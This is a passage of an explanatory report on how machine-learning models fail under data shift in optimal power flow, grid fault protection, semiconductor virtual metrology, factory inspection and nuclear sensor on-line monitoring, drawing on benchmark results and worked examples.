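At 120 MW, the network's schedule costs $2,400 an hour, while the permitted schedule costs $3,200. The network's schedule is cheaper only because it violates the line limit.

The correct schedule follows one formula while the line has spare capacity and another once it is full, and the training examples cover only the first case. As with the mild-winter records in the heating example, more data from the same range would not help, because a 500 MW line would have produced identical examples.

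In a DC problem, the best schedule typically changes in a straight line with the loads for as long as the same limits bind, and the slope changes when a different set binds. Liu and colleagues found more of these sets on larger grids, with 3 in their DC training data for a 30-bus grid, 64 for a 118-bus grid and 1,032 for a 300-bus grid. The error of linear regression, which can learn only one straight-line rule, rose from 0.000% on the smallest grid to 1.0% on the middle one and 2.4% on the largest. According to Chehade and Zhu, the set of full lines also tends to vary drastically within a day's operations, which makes it very hard to predict.

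The jump to 120 MW is covariate shift. A change in the line would be concept shift, because the load is the network's only input. If hot weather reduced the line's capacity to 80 MW, the right schedule for a load of 90 MW would be 80 MW from the cheap plant and 10 MW from the expensive one. The network would still schedule all 90 MW from the cheap plant, overloading the line by 12.5%.

### The ML-OPF-Bench tests

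Earlier studies of learned optimal power flow (OPF) used different grids, loads and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Liu and colleagues tested 13 methods using the same procedure, 11 of them on the DC problem and 12 on the AC problem. Some methods learn only from solved examples, some add the physical constraints to the training objective, and some correct the network's answer afterwards. Each method had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each of three standard test grids. The loads varied randomly around their usual values with a standard deviation of 12%.

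Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models on the 118-bus grid under two kinds of shift, without retraining them. One raised the standard deviation of the loads to 25% and left the operating limits unchanged. The other, the Active Power Increase (API) scenario, had heavy loads, congested lines and different operating limits. The next table gives the average error in generator output, as a percentage of average output, for six of the DC methods. The final column compares the cost of each method's schedule under API with that of the cheapest permitted schedule.

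| DC method, 118-bus grid | Familiar loads | More varied loads | API | Cost difference under API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.013% | 2.073% | 79.277% | −28.9% |
| Plain neural network | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | −29.2% |
| Network with constraint penalties | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | −30.3% |
| Network trained on optimality conditions | 0.838% | 2.159% | 68.787% | −30.2% |
| Network that predicts which limits bind | 0.653% | 17.218% | 77.203% | −71.9% |
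| Penalties plus projection | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | +3.8% |

More varied loads moderately worsened the results of most methods. Across the measures of error, constraint violation and cost, the median increase was about threefold in the DC problem and twofold in the AC problem. The clearest exception in the table is the network that chooses among combinations of binding limits. It can choose only combinations that occurred in training, and more varied loads probably produced new ones.

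Under API, the schedules became useless. With the plain network's DC schedule, the most overloaded line carried on average almost two and a half times its rated capacity. The slack generator, which has to cover whatever the other generators leave unmet, also far exceeded its limit. The schedules looked about 29% cheaper than the true optimum because, as in the two-plant grid, breaking the limits lowers the calculated cost.

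The AC results were similar. The plain network had the best overall ranking under familiar conditions, but its error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected buses, did even worse. After each prediction, a standard power-flow calculation solves for voltages consistent with the proposed schedule. For the graph network, that calculation never converged in the API cases. Even under familiar conditions, it converged for only 38% of the network's predictions on the 300-bus grid.

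These tests do not show whether the models decline gradually or collapse, because they include no measurements between the ordinary scenario and API. API also changes the loads and the limits together, so it mixes covariate shift with concept shift. The shift tests covered only the 118-bus grid, so the size of the effect on a full national grid is unknown.

Even under familiar conditions, a near-optimal cost did not guarantee a usable schedule. On the 300-bus DC problem, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but broke network limits. The total cost is a sum over all the generators, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total and still overload a particular line.

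### Why penalties failed and projection worked

An obvious remedy is to teach the network about the limits. A physics-informed loss does this by adding a term to the training objective that grows when a predicted schedule breaks a constraint:

loss = prediction error + w × constraint violation

The weight w sets how heavily a violation counts. In the two-plant grid, a penalty on flows above 100 MW would have no effect, because no training load exceeds 95 MW and a network that already fits the training examples never breaks the limit during training.

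Lines did reach capacity in some of the benchmark's training cases, and the penalties helped there. On familiar DC loads for the 118-bus grid, the penalty network's combined violations were about a sixth of the plain network's. But a penalty affects only training, and the trained network doesn't check new schedules against the limits. The API scenario also had different limits, and these DC networks couldn't adjust to them because their only input was the loads.

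Liu and colleagues tested five variants of this idea. One used fixed penalties, another adjusted the weights during training, and a third penalised departures from the mathematical conditions for an optimum. The other two learned largely from generation cost and constraint violations, and one of them needed no solved examples. Under API, all five had somewhat larger combined DC violations than the plain network. Training on heavier loads with the new limits might have helped. This would take little extra effort for a method that needs no solved examples, but someone would have to know which loads and limits to include.

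Projection takes the network's schedule and moves it to the nearest schedule that satisfies the current constraints. If p̂ is the prediction, it chooses p to minimise

½ Σ_i (p_i − p̂_i)²

subject to the same balance, generator and line constraints as the DC problem. In the two-plant grid, the nearest permitted schedule to 120 and 0 MW is 100 and 20 MW, which is also the cheapest. The limit comes from the operator's current data and need not have appeared in training.

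The nearest permitted schedule is not always the cheapest, though. Suppose a third plant beside the town generates at $40 per megawatt-hour, and the network still assigns all 120 MW to the cheap plant. Projection reassigns 20 MW without considering cost, so each of the two local plants gets 10 MW and the total is $3,000 an hour. The best schedule gives all 20 MW to the $40 plant and costs $2,800. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the benchmark, where projection under API kept every DC schedule within the limits, but the outputs were still 13% away from the optimum and cost 3.8% more.

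The corresponding AC method, feasibility recovery, checks the neural network's schedule and calls a conventional OPF solver if the schedule breaks a limit. It almost exactly reproduced the optimal schedules under API because the solver had calculated them. Recovery took about 600 milliseconds per case, compared with 433 for the reference solver on the ordinary 118-bus problem, so the neural network saved no time there. On the 300-bus grid, recovery was much faster than the reference solver but failed in 108 of 1,000 familiar cases. Projection in the DC problem kept more of the speed advantage, taking about 7 milliseconds under API, compared with 420 for the reference solver on the ordinary problem.

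Correction has to cover all the limits that matter. Another AC method adjusted the schedule only when generators exceeded their limits on reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltage. Its error under API was 78%, and it left lines badly overloaded. Liu and colleagues caution that the success of projection and recovery cannot be attributed entirely to their neural networks, because both methods receive the new constraints and optimise again. That seems right, and for recovery the network contributed almost nothing to the final answer.

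### When a line disconnects

Grid operators must be able to lose any single line without a wider failure, a standard known as the N−1 criterion. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues tested whether learned models met a similar standard in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (2024). They studied power flow, the task of calculating currents and voltages from given generator outputs, which is a simpler problem than OPF. An error in this calculation could hide an overload from the operator.

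When Dogoulis and colleagues removed a line at random from grids that the models had learned intact, the mean squared error generally rose by a factor of 10 to 100. The best model's error went from 0.051 to 1.467 on a 14-bus grid, and from 0.113 to 7.897 on a 118-bus grid. These figures are squared. In ordinary units, the typical error rose to about five times its original level on the smaller grid and eight times on the larger one, which would still be a serious loss of accuracy in a safety check.

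The researchers recovered much of the loss by including line cuts in the 14-bus training data. When they included cuts with a probability of 10%, the same model's error on cuts it had not seen fell to 0.078. Even a probability of 1% lowered it to 0.141. Narrow training data was therefore part of the problem in 2024, although no training set can include every combination of failures on a large grid.

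Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, attribute the failure to a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. When a line disconnects, power takes other routes, so the same loads produce different voltages. For a model that receives only the loads, this is concept shift. A graph network can also take the new grid layout as an input, but must then extrapolate to an unfamiliar layout. In their tests, such a network still lost one to two orders of magnitude of accuracy.

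Their remedy uses a few hundred conventional solutions for the changed grid. Before training, they rescale the outputs using their averages and covariances. After an outage, they recalculate these from the new solutions and use them to convert the network's predictions back into physical quantities. This reduced the overall error by a factor of 6 to 28 without retraining, but someone must first run the conventional solver on the new layout.

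Other recent models perform better from the start. When two lines were out on a 14-bus grid, the voltage error of the graph network in *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) roughly doubled but stayed below a thousandth of the nominal voltage. The 2024 result therefore doesn't apply to every current model.

Moving to an entirely different grid is harder. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained graph networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. A physics-informed loss, which penalised any mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus, did help the two models that had previously been trained only on solved examples. This result probably differs from the OPF benchmark's because power must balance the same way on every grid, whereas line and generator limits vary. Randomly changing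 the electrical properties of the training lines also reduced one model's error by up to 54.6%. Yet training on all three smaller grids did not match training on the 500-bus grid itself, and Sanghi and colleagues consider closing that gap necessary for trustworthy deployment.

Chehade and Zhu avoid much of the problem by giving the network very little to learn. Each layer of their model, Loop-OPF, performs one step of a conventional optimisation method, with the current loads, limits and grid layout as inputs. Training sets only two numbers per grid, which control the size of the steps. If the steps converge, the answer is optimal under standard assumptions for the DC problem, whatever values training produced, and poor values mainly slow the calculation.

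Loop-OPF was tested on line and generator outages that were absent from its training data. Its error in generator output was at most 0.85% on four grids of up to 9,241 buses. Two networks that received the changed layout as input had errors of 1.7% to 56% on the three congested grids. Loop-OPF still overloaded some lines because it had to stop after a limited number of steps, and its average worst line overload reached 1.6% on one grid. The tests covered only the DC problem, so they do not show how well the approach would work on AC-OPF, where convergence no longer guarantees the cheapest solution.

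### Fault protection under shifted conditions

Learned models do not always perform worse when the test data change. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) tested models for grid protection, the equipment that recognises a fault, such as a short circuit, and disconnects the affected part of the grid. The models took 50-millisecond stretches of simulated current and voltage as input. Their main tasks included detecting a fault, identifying its type and estimating its position along a line.

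The benchmark covers four simulated grids, from 20 to 345 kilovolts. For each grid, the researchers trained and tested models on cases with varying operating conditions, then tested them again on a separate set with a fixed operating state and fault properties that followed a planned sequence. On a simple grid with two parallel lines, the average error in locating a fault fell from 16.1% of the line's length to 5.2%.

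The lower error on the shifted set doesn't show that the model had become more robust, and Oelhaf and colleagues warn against reading it that way. That set had one operating state and placed its faults at only five positions, so it may have been easier even though it differed from the training data. The result doesn't contradict the OPF benchmark, whose API scenario made the grid more congested and changed its limits.

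Some fault detectors failed badly on the same shifted data. Oelhaf and colleagues scored detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and fault-free periods. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Several random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, fell to about 0.50 because they labelled almost everything as a fault. They missed very few faults but raised nearly constant false alarms before and after them.

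On the two-line grid, a simple rule that signals a fault when the current exceeds a threshold scored 0.916, while the learned detector chosen on validation data scored 0.499. On another grid, the rule led by only 0.914 to 0.886, and several neural networks scored about 0.99 under the shift, so the rule was not better in general. However, the validation data resembled the training data, and using it to choose a detector sometimes selected a model that was useless on the shifted set.

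The fault-detection task had no harmless switching events among its negative examples, so a high score does not show that a detector would keep a healthy line connected during routine switching. The simulations also omit much of the variation in real sensors and communications. Oelhaf and colleagues do not claim that their models are ready for use.

### Use on real grids

None of the researchers cited here describes a surrogate that runs a real grid. The overloaded lines and missed limits above occurred in simulations and on standard test networks. In 2024 Dogoulis and colleagues judged that AI methods for power flow were not yet ready for industry, and Chehade and Zhu still treat the practical deployment of learned OPF as a goal. An operator or software supplier could be using such a model without disclosing it, but these papers give no sign of that. Liu and colleagues, whose own best-ranked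 AC model failed under heavy, congested loads, want stress tests under those conditions before anyone trusts these methods in operation.

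## Factory inspection and fault detection after a process change

Factory staff deliberately change the process when they switch to a new product, clean a machine, replace a worn part or open a fresh batch of material. Each of these changes can alter the readings that a learned model uses, and so can a fault. When the readings change, somebody has to work out whether the model is out of date or the machine is breaking down.

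### Where factories use learned models

Visual inspection models search camera images for defects such as scratches or missing pieces. Predictive maintenance models monitor measurements such as motor current and torque for signs that a part is about to fail. Soft sensors use readings the plant already collects to estimate a quantity that would be slow or expensive to measure. Chip makers call this virtual metrology.

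The causes of data shift differ between uses. Camera images change with the lighting and the product's design. A rolling mill's motor current depends on the thickness and strength of the steel as well as the condition of the bearings. Kaneko and Funatsu (2015) write in *Ensemble Locally-Weighted Partial Least Squares Model and Its Application to Industrial Plants* that the errors of soft sensors in chemical plants grow as catalysts lose performance, raw materials change and deposits build up in pipes.

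Wear and deposits usually shift a machine's readings slowly, and maintenance then shifts them in one jump. Records from chip factories suggest that maintenance does not always return a machine to the same condition, so training data from a few maintenance cycles may not cover most of the readings a model will later receive.

### Estimating etch results after maintenance

Plasma etching uses electrically charged gas to cut trenches into silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers make into chips. Trench depth matters, but measuring it takes time. In *Virtual Metrology for Plasma Etch using Tool Variables* (2009), Lynn, Ringwood and colleagues studied an etching machine where staff measured only about 4% of wafers and got the results up to three days later. Sensors recorded gas flow, pressure and power for every wafer, so a model could estimate the etch rate for the unmeasured ones. Maintenance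 interrupted the record about once every 1,000 wafers.

In a follow-up, *Weighted windowed PLS models for virtual metrology*, Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt (2010) compared a fixed model with one that kept updating. They fitted a linear model to the first 270 measured wafers, which covered seven maintenance cycles. When the etch rate later shifted, its predictions did not follow the shift. They refitted the updating model after every new measurement, always using the latest 270. They gave recent wafers more weight than old ones, and gave the most weight to wafers etched since the last maintenance. With the previous measured etch rate as an extra input, the updating model explained about 73% of the variation in the remaining 524 measurements.

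*Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012) used data from the same six months of production and found a much smaller loss of accuracy. A neural network's average error was 1.63% on the last 30% of measured wafers, compared with 1.26% when the test wafers were spread through the whole record, so that the training data covered the same conditions. A linear model did equally well on both tests. However, the etch rates at the end of the record happened to fall within a narrow range, which made that period easier to predict.

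The 2012 analysis also shows why seven maintenance cycles may not be enough. The sensor readings fell into four distinct groups, and maintenance moved the machine from one group to another. One group occurred in only one cycle. When a machine is in such a rare state, Lynn and colleagues suggest measuring more wafers until there is enough data for a new model.

The largest loss in a production record appears in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study with five co-authors at Samsung Electronics. The researchers used two sets of real etching data, with 899 and 5,798 wafers, to predict the size of tiny structures on the chip. They trained the models on the first 25% of wafers in each set, used a further 5% for tuning, and tested on the next 10% and then the final 60%. The table gives the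 root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large ones. The two datasets may use different scales, so errors can be safely compared only within each dataset.

| Model | Dataset 1, next 10% | Dataset 1, final 60% | Dataset 2, next 10% | Dataset 2, final 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
| Fixed neural network | 0.172 | 1.292 | 1.048 | 1.151 |
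| Linear model refitted on recent wafers | 0.195 | 0.728 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| GRAPE, the new method | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |

In the first dataset, the fixed linear model's error rose more than sevenfold. At one point in that record the true values jumped to a new level, but the fixed models kept predicting values close to the old one, so their error was about as large as the jump. In the second dataset the change was more gradual and the error barely rose, but the fixed models were poor from the start. On the next 10% of wafers, their predictions were already worse than always guessing the average for those wafers.

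The good early score in the first dataset was also less impressive than it looks. Judging from the published figures, always guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.18 on those wafers, compared with 0.171 for the linear model. The values varied so little that there was hardly anything to predict, so the test could not show how accurate the model would be once the values shifted.

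GRAPE keeps a linear model fixed and adds two corrections, which it updates after each measured wafer. One adjusts the influence of sensor features that correlated with past errors. The other tracks the recent average error for each machine and chamber and adds it to the next estimate. Without this second correction, the error on the final 60% of the first dataset was 1.233, almost as high as the fixed model's. Since a simple offset removed most of the added error, the relation between the sensor readings and the result had probably changed (concept shift). But a linear model that extrapolates poorly to new readings could produce a similar pattern. Choi and colleagues name maintenance as a common cause of abrupt shifts but do not trace this jump to a particular event.

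They also assumed that the true measurement of each wafer arrived before the next prediction. In the plant that Lynn and colleagues studied, measurements took up to three days to arrive, and the machine etched about 100 wafers a day. After an abrupt change, the machine could etch about 300 wafers before the first correction, and for those wafers an updating model would do little better than a fixed one.

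### When a harmless change looks like a fault

Virtual metrology can recover because somebody eventually measures a wafer, but fault detection often lacks such a check. Serious failures are rare, so developers commonly train a detector on healthy readings alone. The detector learns P(x) for a healthy machine and raises an alarm when a new reading is improbable under that distribution. But a reading can be improbable because a bearing is failing or because the machine has started on a product that was missing from the training data. The detector was trained on neither case, so it treats them alike.

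Letting the detector update itself creates the opposite danger. If it learns from recent readings without confirmation that the machine was healthy, it may treat a failing bearing's readings as normal and stop raising alarms. The corrections in virtual metrology are safer in this respect, because measuring a wafer shows whether the etching went wrong.

In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish failures in the cold rolling of steel from healthy changes, such as a new product, which they call "domain shifts". A cold rolling mill makes steel strip thinner by passing it through successive pairs of rolls, called stands. Working with a Polish steel factory, the researchers used real measurements to develop a simulator of a four-stand mill. The simulator produced 10,000 readings covering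 four products and one failure, in a bearing on the second stand.

| Readings | What the mill was doing | Share labelled anomalous | Change detected at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8,000 | Product 1 | 8.5% | – |
| 8,001–8,500 | Product 2 | 10.8% | 8,010 |
| 8,501–9,000 | Product 2, with the bearing failing | 77.4% | 8,550 |
| 9,001–9,500 | Product 3 | 6% | 9,042 |
| 9,501–10,000 | Product 4 | 12.6% | 9,515 |

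The researchers trained four standard detectors on Product 1. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild healthy readings and flags any reading it rebuilds badly. Of the other three, one looked for readings that were easy to isolate from the rest, one for readings in sparse regions, and one for readings outside a learned boundary. All four tended to flag the new products as well as the failure. The paper shows this in plots but gives no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how badly even the best detector performed.

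The proposed method first uses a change detector to compare new current and torque readings with those from a reference period. The detector found all four changes within 50 readings but, like the standard detectors, could not distinguish the failure from the other changes. After each change, a classifier trained on Product 1 adapts to the new data in batches of 50 readings. SHAP, an explanation tool, then estimates how much each sensor contributes to the classifier's output. When the bearing began to fail, the typical contribution of current and torque on the second stand dropped clearly below its level for the healthy products.

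A specialist who knows the mill looks at the plots of these contributions, checks any surprising change against the raw signals and recent repairs, and then decides whether to stop the mill. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues also tried to automate this step by running a change test on the contributions. The test flagged a change on the second stand but also reported changes in torque on the third and fourth, which were probably false alarms. An expert from the steel factory confirmed the experiment's results, but had also told the researchers beforehand that current and torque were the signals to watch for bearing damage.

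One simulated failure is weak evidence, and the task was easier than it might be on a real line. The bearing began to fail halfway through the run of Product 2, when the thickness and width of the steel had not changed, so an engineer with the production schedule would have seen at once that a product change could not explain the new readings. A bearing failure that began just as a new product started would be much harder to identify.

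A bigger problem is that the classifier can't adapt until somebody labels readings from the new product as normal or anomalous. If the factory had those labels in time, it could distinguish the failure from a healthy product by counting them, since the share of anomalous readings was at most 13% for the healthy products and 77% during the failure. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues did not compare the method with this simpler rule. They also assume that the products have enough in common for the classifier to carry over what it learned, and they acknowledge that gradual shifts remain hard to detect.

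### Inspection under changed lighting

Changes in lighting cause a similar problem for cameras. A dimming lamp or a reflection on a metal surface changes many pixels without changing the product, while a real scratch may change only a few. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that inspection models also train mostly on good products because defective ones are hard to collect in production.

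Researchers long compared such models on the MVTec AD dataset, on which the best models now differ by less than a percentage point. The machine-vision company MVTec therefore released a harder dataset, which Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) describe in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*. It has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object, including metal cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. The training images show only defect-free objects. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret so that developers cannot tune their models to those answers. The lighting conditions include normal light, underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps, according to *SuperAD* (2025).

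One part of the secret test uses the same lighting as the training images, and another shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. Because the objects and defects are identical, any difference in the scores comes from the lighting. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for several methods as F1, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the model flags. A perfect score is 100%.

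| Method | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The methods varied widely in their sensitivity to lighting. EfficientAD lost about half its score, while the three best methods lost 4% to 9% of theirs. MSFlow, another inspection method, lost 51% on a different measure of how well it located defects. The losses would probably be larger on images taken only under unfamiliar lighting, since the mixed set also contains images under familiar lighting.

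SuperADD stores numerical descriptions of image patches from good products and flags a patch if nothing in the store closely resembles it. Before building the store, its developers randomly brighten or darken the training images by up to 20%, so the store covers some new lighting conditions. This may partly explain why SuperADD's loss is small, but it differs from older methods in other ways, including its newer image model.

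The averages hide some near-total failures. SuperADD lost three percentage points on average, but its score on metal cans fell from 11.6% under familiar light to 0.4% under mixed light. Its score on rice rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.3%, while EfficientAD's score on rice fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Changed lighting is also only one reason the new dataset is difficult. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained an established method on both datasets and measured how well it ranked defective images above good ones. On a scale where 50 is chance, the method scored 99.7 on the old dataset and 63.4 on the new one. Fainter defects and transparent objects contributed to this drop, so it is stronger evidence of how easy the old benchmark was than of how robust the method is to changes in lighting.

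### Stopping for nothing and missing a fault

A false alarm can stop a production line and lead to unnecessary maintenance, but a missed fault can cost much more. Lynn and colleagues warned in 2009 that an etching machine running outside its specification unnoticed can produce days of scrap or be damaged itself. If virtual metrology is used to adjust the machine's settings, a wrong estimate can also cause defects by making the controller change a process that was working properly.

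The best alarm threshold depends on the ratio of these costs. Let p be the probability that the machine has a fault, given its readings. Stopping pays on average if

p × cost of a missed fault > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

Suppose a needless stop costs $10,000 and a missed fault costs $490,000 (both figures are invented). The factory should stop whenever the probability of a fault, p, exceeds 2%. If p were 4% at every stop, 24 out of 25 stops would be needless on average, but stopping would still save money.

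The calculation requires a reliable value of p, the probability of a fault, but most detectors only score how unusual a reading is. Engineers use past data to choose a threshold for that score. After a product change, healthy readings can all score higher, so a score that used to mean a 2% chance of a fault may now mean almost no chance. In visual inspection, a change of lighting can cause the system to reject good parts or pass bad ones. F1 combines both kinds of error, so published F1 scores don't show which kind increased.

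Repeated false alarms also change how people respond. Suppose a mill changes product 20 times in a month and has one bearing failure, and the detector raises an alarm for all 21 events. An operator who dismisses every alarm as a product change will be right 20 times out of 21. Checking takes time and usually finds nothing, so each false alarm makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Staff may mute the detector during product changes, when a wrongly fitted part or a bad setting is also more likely. None of the studies described here measured how operators reacted, so this is an argument from incentives, but it suggests that a detector can stop being useful even though it can still detect a failing bearing.

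Including planned changes in the model's inputs would remove some of these alarms. A factory usually has its production and maintenance schedules in advance and could use them much as PJM could have used a reliable list of school closures. If the product is an input, a detector can judge each reading against earlier runs of the same product. When the mill makes a new product, somebody has to check the first runs by hand.

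### How much of the evidence comes from running plants

The etching studies used records from real production, but the researchers ran their models on the data afterwards, so none of the models controlled a machine or decided which wafers to scrap. The steel data came from a simulator, and the lighting results came from a dataset that MVTec built for testing. These studies therefore measured errors in prediction and detection, but did not count stopped lines or defective products that reached customers.

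Inspection research is especially removed from factory conditions. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* reports that two earlier evaluations included no real-world product classes and a third included 10 out of 52, while its own includes 25 out of 65. *ISP-AD*, which presents a dataset of screen-printing defects collected partly on a factory floor, states that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so overstate how well the methods would work in industry.

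Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. Choi and colleagues released only anonymised features because chip makers treat the original sensor signals as confidential. A company has even less reason to report that its detector stopped production over a false alarm or missed a bad batch, so the lack of published failures is weak evidence that they are rare.

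## Sensor monitoring and reactor models in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have years of readings from normal operation and almost none from accidents. A model trained on the normal readings can describe a plant's usual state accurately. But when staff change how the plant runs, the model may report a fault where there is none, as the steel mill's detectors did with new products. It is also hard to test whether the model would detect a real accident.

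### Where nuclear plants use learned models

Many AI tools in US nuclear plants do work for which the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets no requirements. In *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, Slider and Voelsing (2025) of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, reported strong interest and hundreds of use cases across all plant departments. Many of the tools find information or automate routine tasks, and people check the outputs and make the decisions. Slider and Voelsing expected the first submissions to the NRC to involve image and pattern recognition, and generative AI to come later.

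Other models monitor equipment. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), many nuclear applications involve parts of the plant with no safety role. At the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the supplier Curtiss-Wright described pattern-recognition software that raises an alarm before a reading reaches its conventional limit. Bad or unreliable instruments cause most of its alarms, so even a correct alarm often indicates a sensor fault rather than a problem with the machine.

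None of these documents describes a learned model that performs a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor or keeping it cool. Reactor protection systems act automatically when a reading crosses a fixed limit. In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts, the CNSC and the ONR, found limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security, and much research on possible uses.

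Some of the plans involve safety equipment more directly. In a report for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how operators might use machine learning, among other techniques, to meet testing requirements for safety-related components. TerraPower, which hopes to open a reactor in Wyoming in 2030, told the NRC's meeting that it could monitor every valve continuously and that engineers could use the data to schedule maintenance. It did not say whether it would use learned models for the monitoring.

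A model can affect safety without operating any safety equipment. The three regulators give the example of a model that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. If the advice is wrong, the turbine may trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor and make an avoidable demand on its protection system.

### Checking a sensor against stored readings

Plants have traditionally calibrated their instruments by hand at each refuelling outage. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) reports that fewer than 5% of these instruments needed correction. Needless calibration can damage a sound instrument or leave it badly adjusted, and drift that starts just after an outage may go unnoticed until the next one. On-line monitoring checks sensors while the plant is running by estimating what each one should read. The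 difference between the reading and the estimate is the residual, and a large residual suggests that the sensor needs calibration.

One way to make the estimate is auto-associative kernel regression. The program stores sets of readings from a period when the sensors were accurate. It compares the current set with each stored set and takes an average of the stored sets, giving the most similar ones the most weight. "Auto-associative" means that the inputs and outputs are the same quantities. If x_i is the stored set number i and x̂ is the estimate, then

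x̂ = Σ_i w_i x_i / Σ_i w_i

w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2h²))

Here d_i is the distance between the current set and stored set i. The width h determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

Suppose a plant has stored three pairs of readings for power, in per cent, and coolant temperature, in °C: (90, 310), (95, 315) and (100, 320). The width is 5, and all the figures are invented. A real system would store many more sets of readings. It would also rescale them first, because a difference of 1% in power may not matter as much as a difference of 1 °C.

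The plant then receives approval for an uprate, a permanent increase in its maximum power. It now runs at 105% of the old maximum and 325 °C, and both sensors are accurate. The squared distance to the nearest stored pair is 5² + 5² = 50, which gives a weight of exp(−50/50), or 0.368. The other two weights are 0.018 and 0.0001. The temperature estimate is therefore

(0.368 × 320 + 0.018 × 315 + 0.0001 × 310) / (0.368 + 0.018 + 0.0001) ≈ 319.8 °C

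The sound sensor seems to read about 5.2 °C too high. The next table compares this result with three other situations.

| Plant power | Condition of temperature sensor | Reading (°C) | Estimate (°C) | Residual (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Accurate | 315 | 315.0 | 0.0 |
| 95% | Reads 5 °C too high | 320 | 317.0 | 3.0 |
| 105% | Accurate | 325 | 319.8 | 5.2 |
| 105% | Reads 5 °C too low | 320 | 319.4 | 0.6 |

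At 95% power, a sensor error of 5 °C produces a residual of only 3.0 °C, because the faulty reading is also an input and pulls the estimate towards itself. Engineers call this spillover. Any alarm threshold low enough to catch that fault will also flag the accurate sensor after the uprate. In the last row, the faulty temperature sensor has almost no residual, while the accurate power sensor has one of 5.6 percentage points, so maintenance staff would probably check the power sensor.

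A weighted average can never exceed the highest stored value, so no kernel width would bring the temperature estimate above 320 °C. The straight line in the heating example at least continued its trend into colder weather, but kernel regression stays near the closest stored reading, as PJM's search for similar days did. The uprate causes covariate shift, because temperature still rises by 1 °C for each percentage point of power. If the plant also changed its coolant flow, that relation could change, and then even familiar power levels would produce false residuals.

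Storing the new pair (105, 325) would cut the residual from 5.2 to 1.5 °C. But someone first has to confirm that the sensors are accurate at the new power level, or the plant may store a drifting sensor's readings as healthy ones.

### The NRC's evaluation of 2000

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, submitted a report on on-line monitoring to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It wanted generic approval for the technique, according to EPRI and the U.S. Department of Energy's *On-Line Monitoring* (2002). Under its proposal, plant staff would calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, plus any that the monitoring flagged. They would calibrate every safety-related sensor at least once every eight years.

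NRC staff objected that monitoring would not check an instrument over its full range and that its estimates were less accurate than the reference values used in manual calibration. EPRI's representatives met them in February 2000 and presented the Multivariate State Estimation Technique, which also builds its estimates from stored readings (Olshan, 2000, *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report*). That July, the NRC accepted the general concept but set 14 requirements for plants that wanted to calibrate safety-related instruments less often. It did not review or endorse any particular algorithm.

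The NRC requires that the algorithm be able to distinguish a change in the plant from drift in the instrument, or that the operator have administrative controls that compensate. In the uprate example, kernel regression with only three stored pairs cannot make this distinction once the plant exceeds its old maximum power. The NRC also requires a limit beyond which the operator declares an instrument inoperable, and a sound safety sensor could cross that limit just because the plant has changed.

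The 14 requirements, as condensed in the NRC's 2006 review, do not explicitly require training data to cover the future operating range. The review treats that coverage as an assumption of the methods and lists checking it as a challenge for operators. Other requirements address parts of the problem. Operators must normally exclude instruments that always run near the end of their calibrated range, and must test the software with simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use.

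The NRC was also concerned about single-point monitoring. A reactor spends most of its time at steady power, so the readings cluster around one state. The trip setpoint, the reading at which the protection system acts, lies away from that state, so agreement at normal power does not prove that the sensor is accurate at the setpoint. Operators therefore have to add an allowance for this uncertainty, based on past calibration data or on a statistical study by EPRI.

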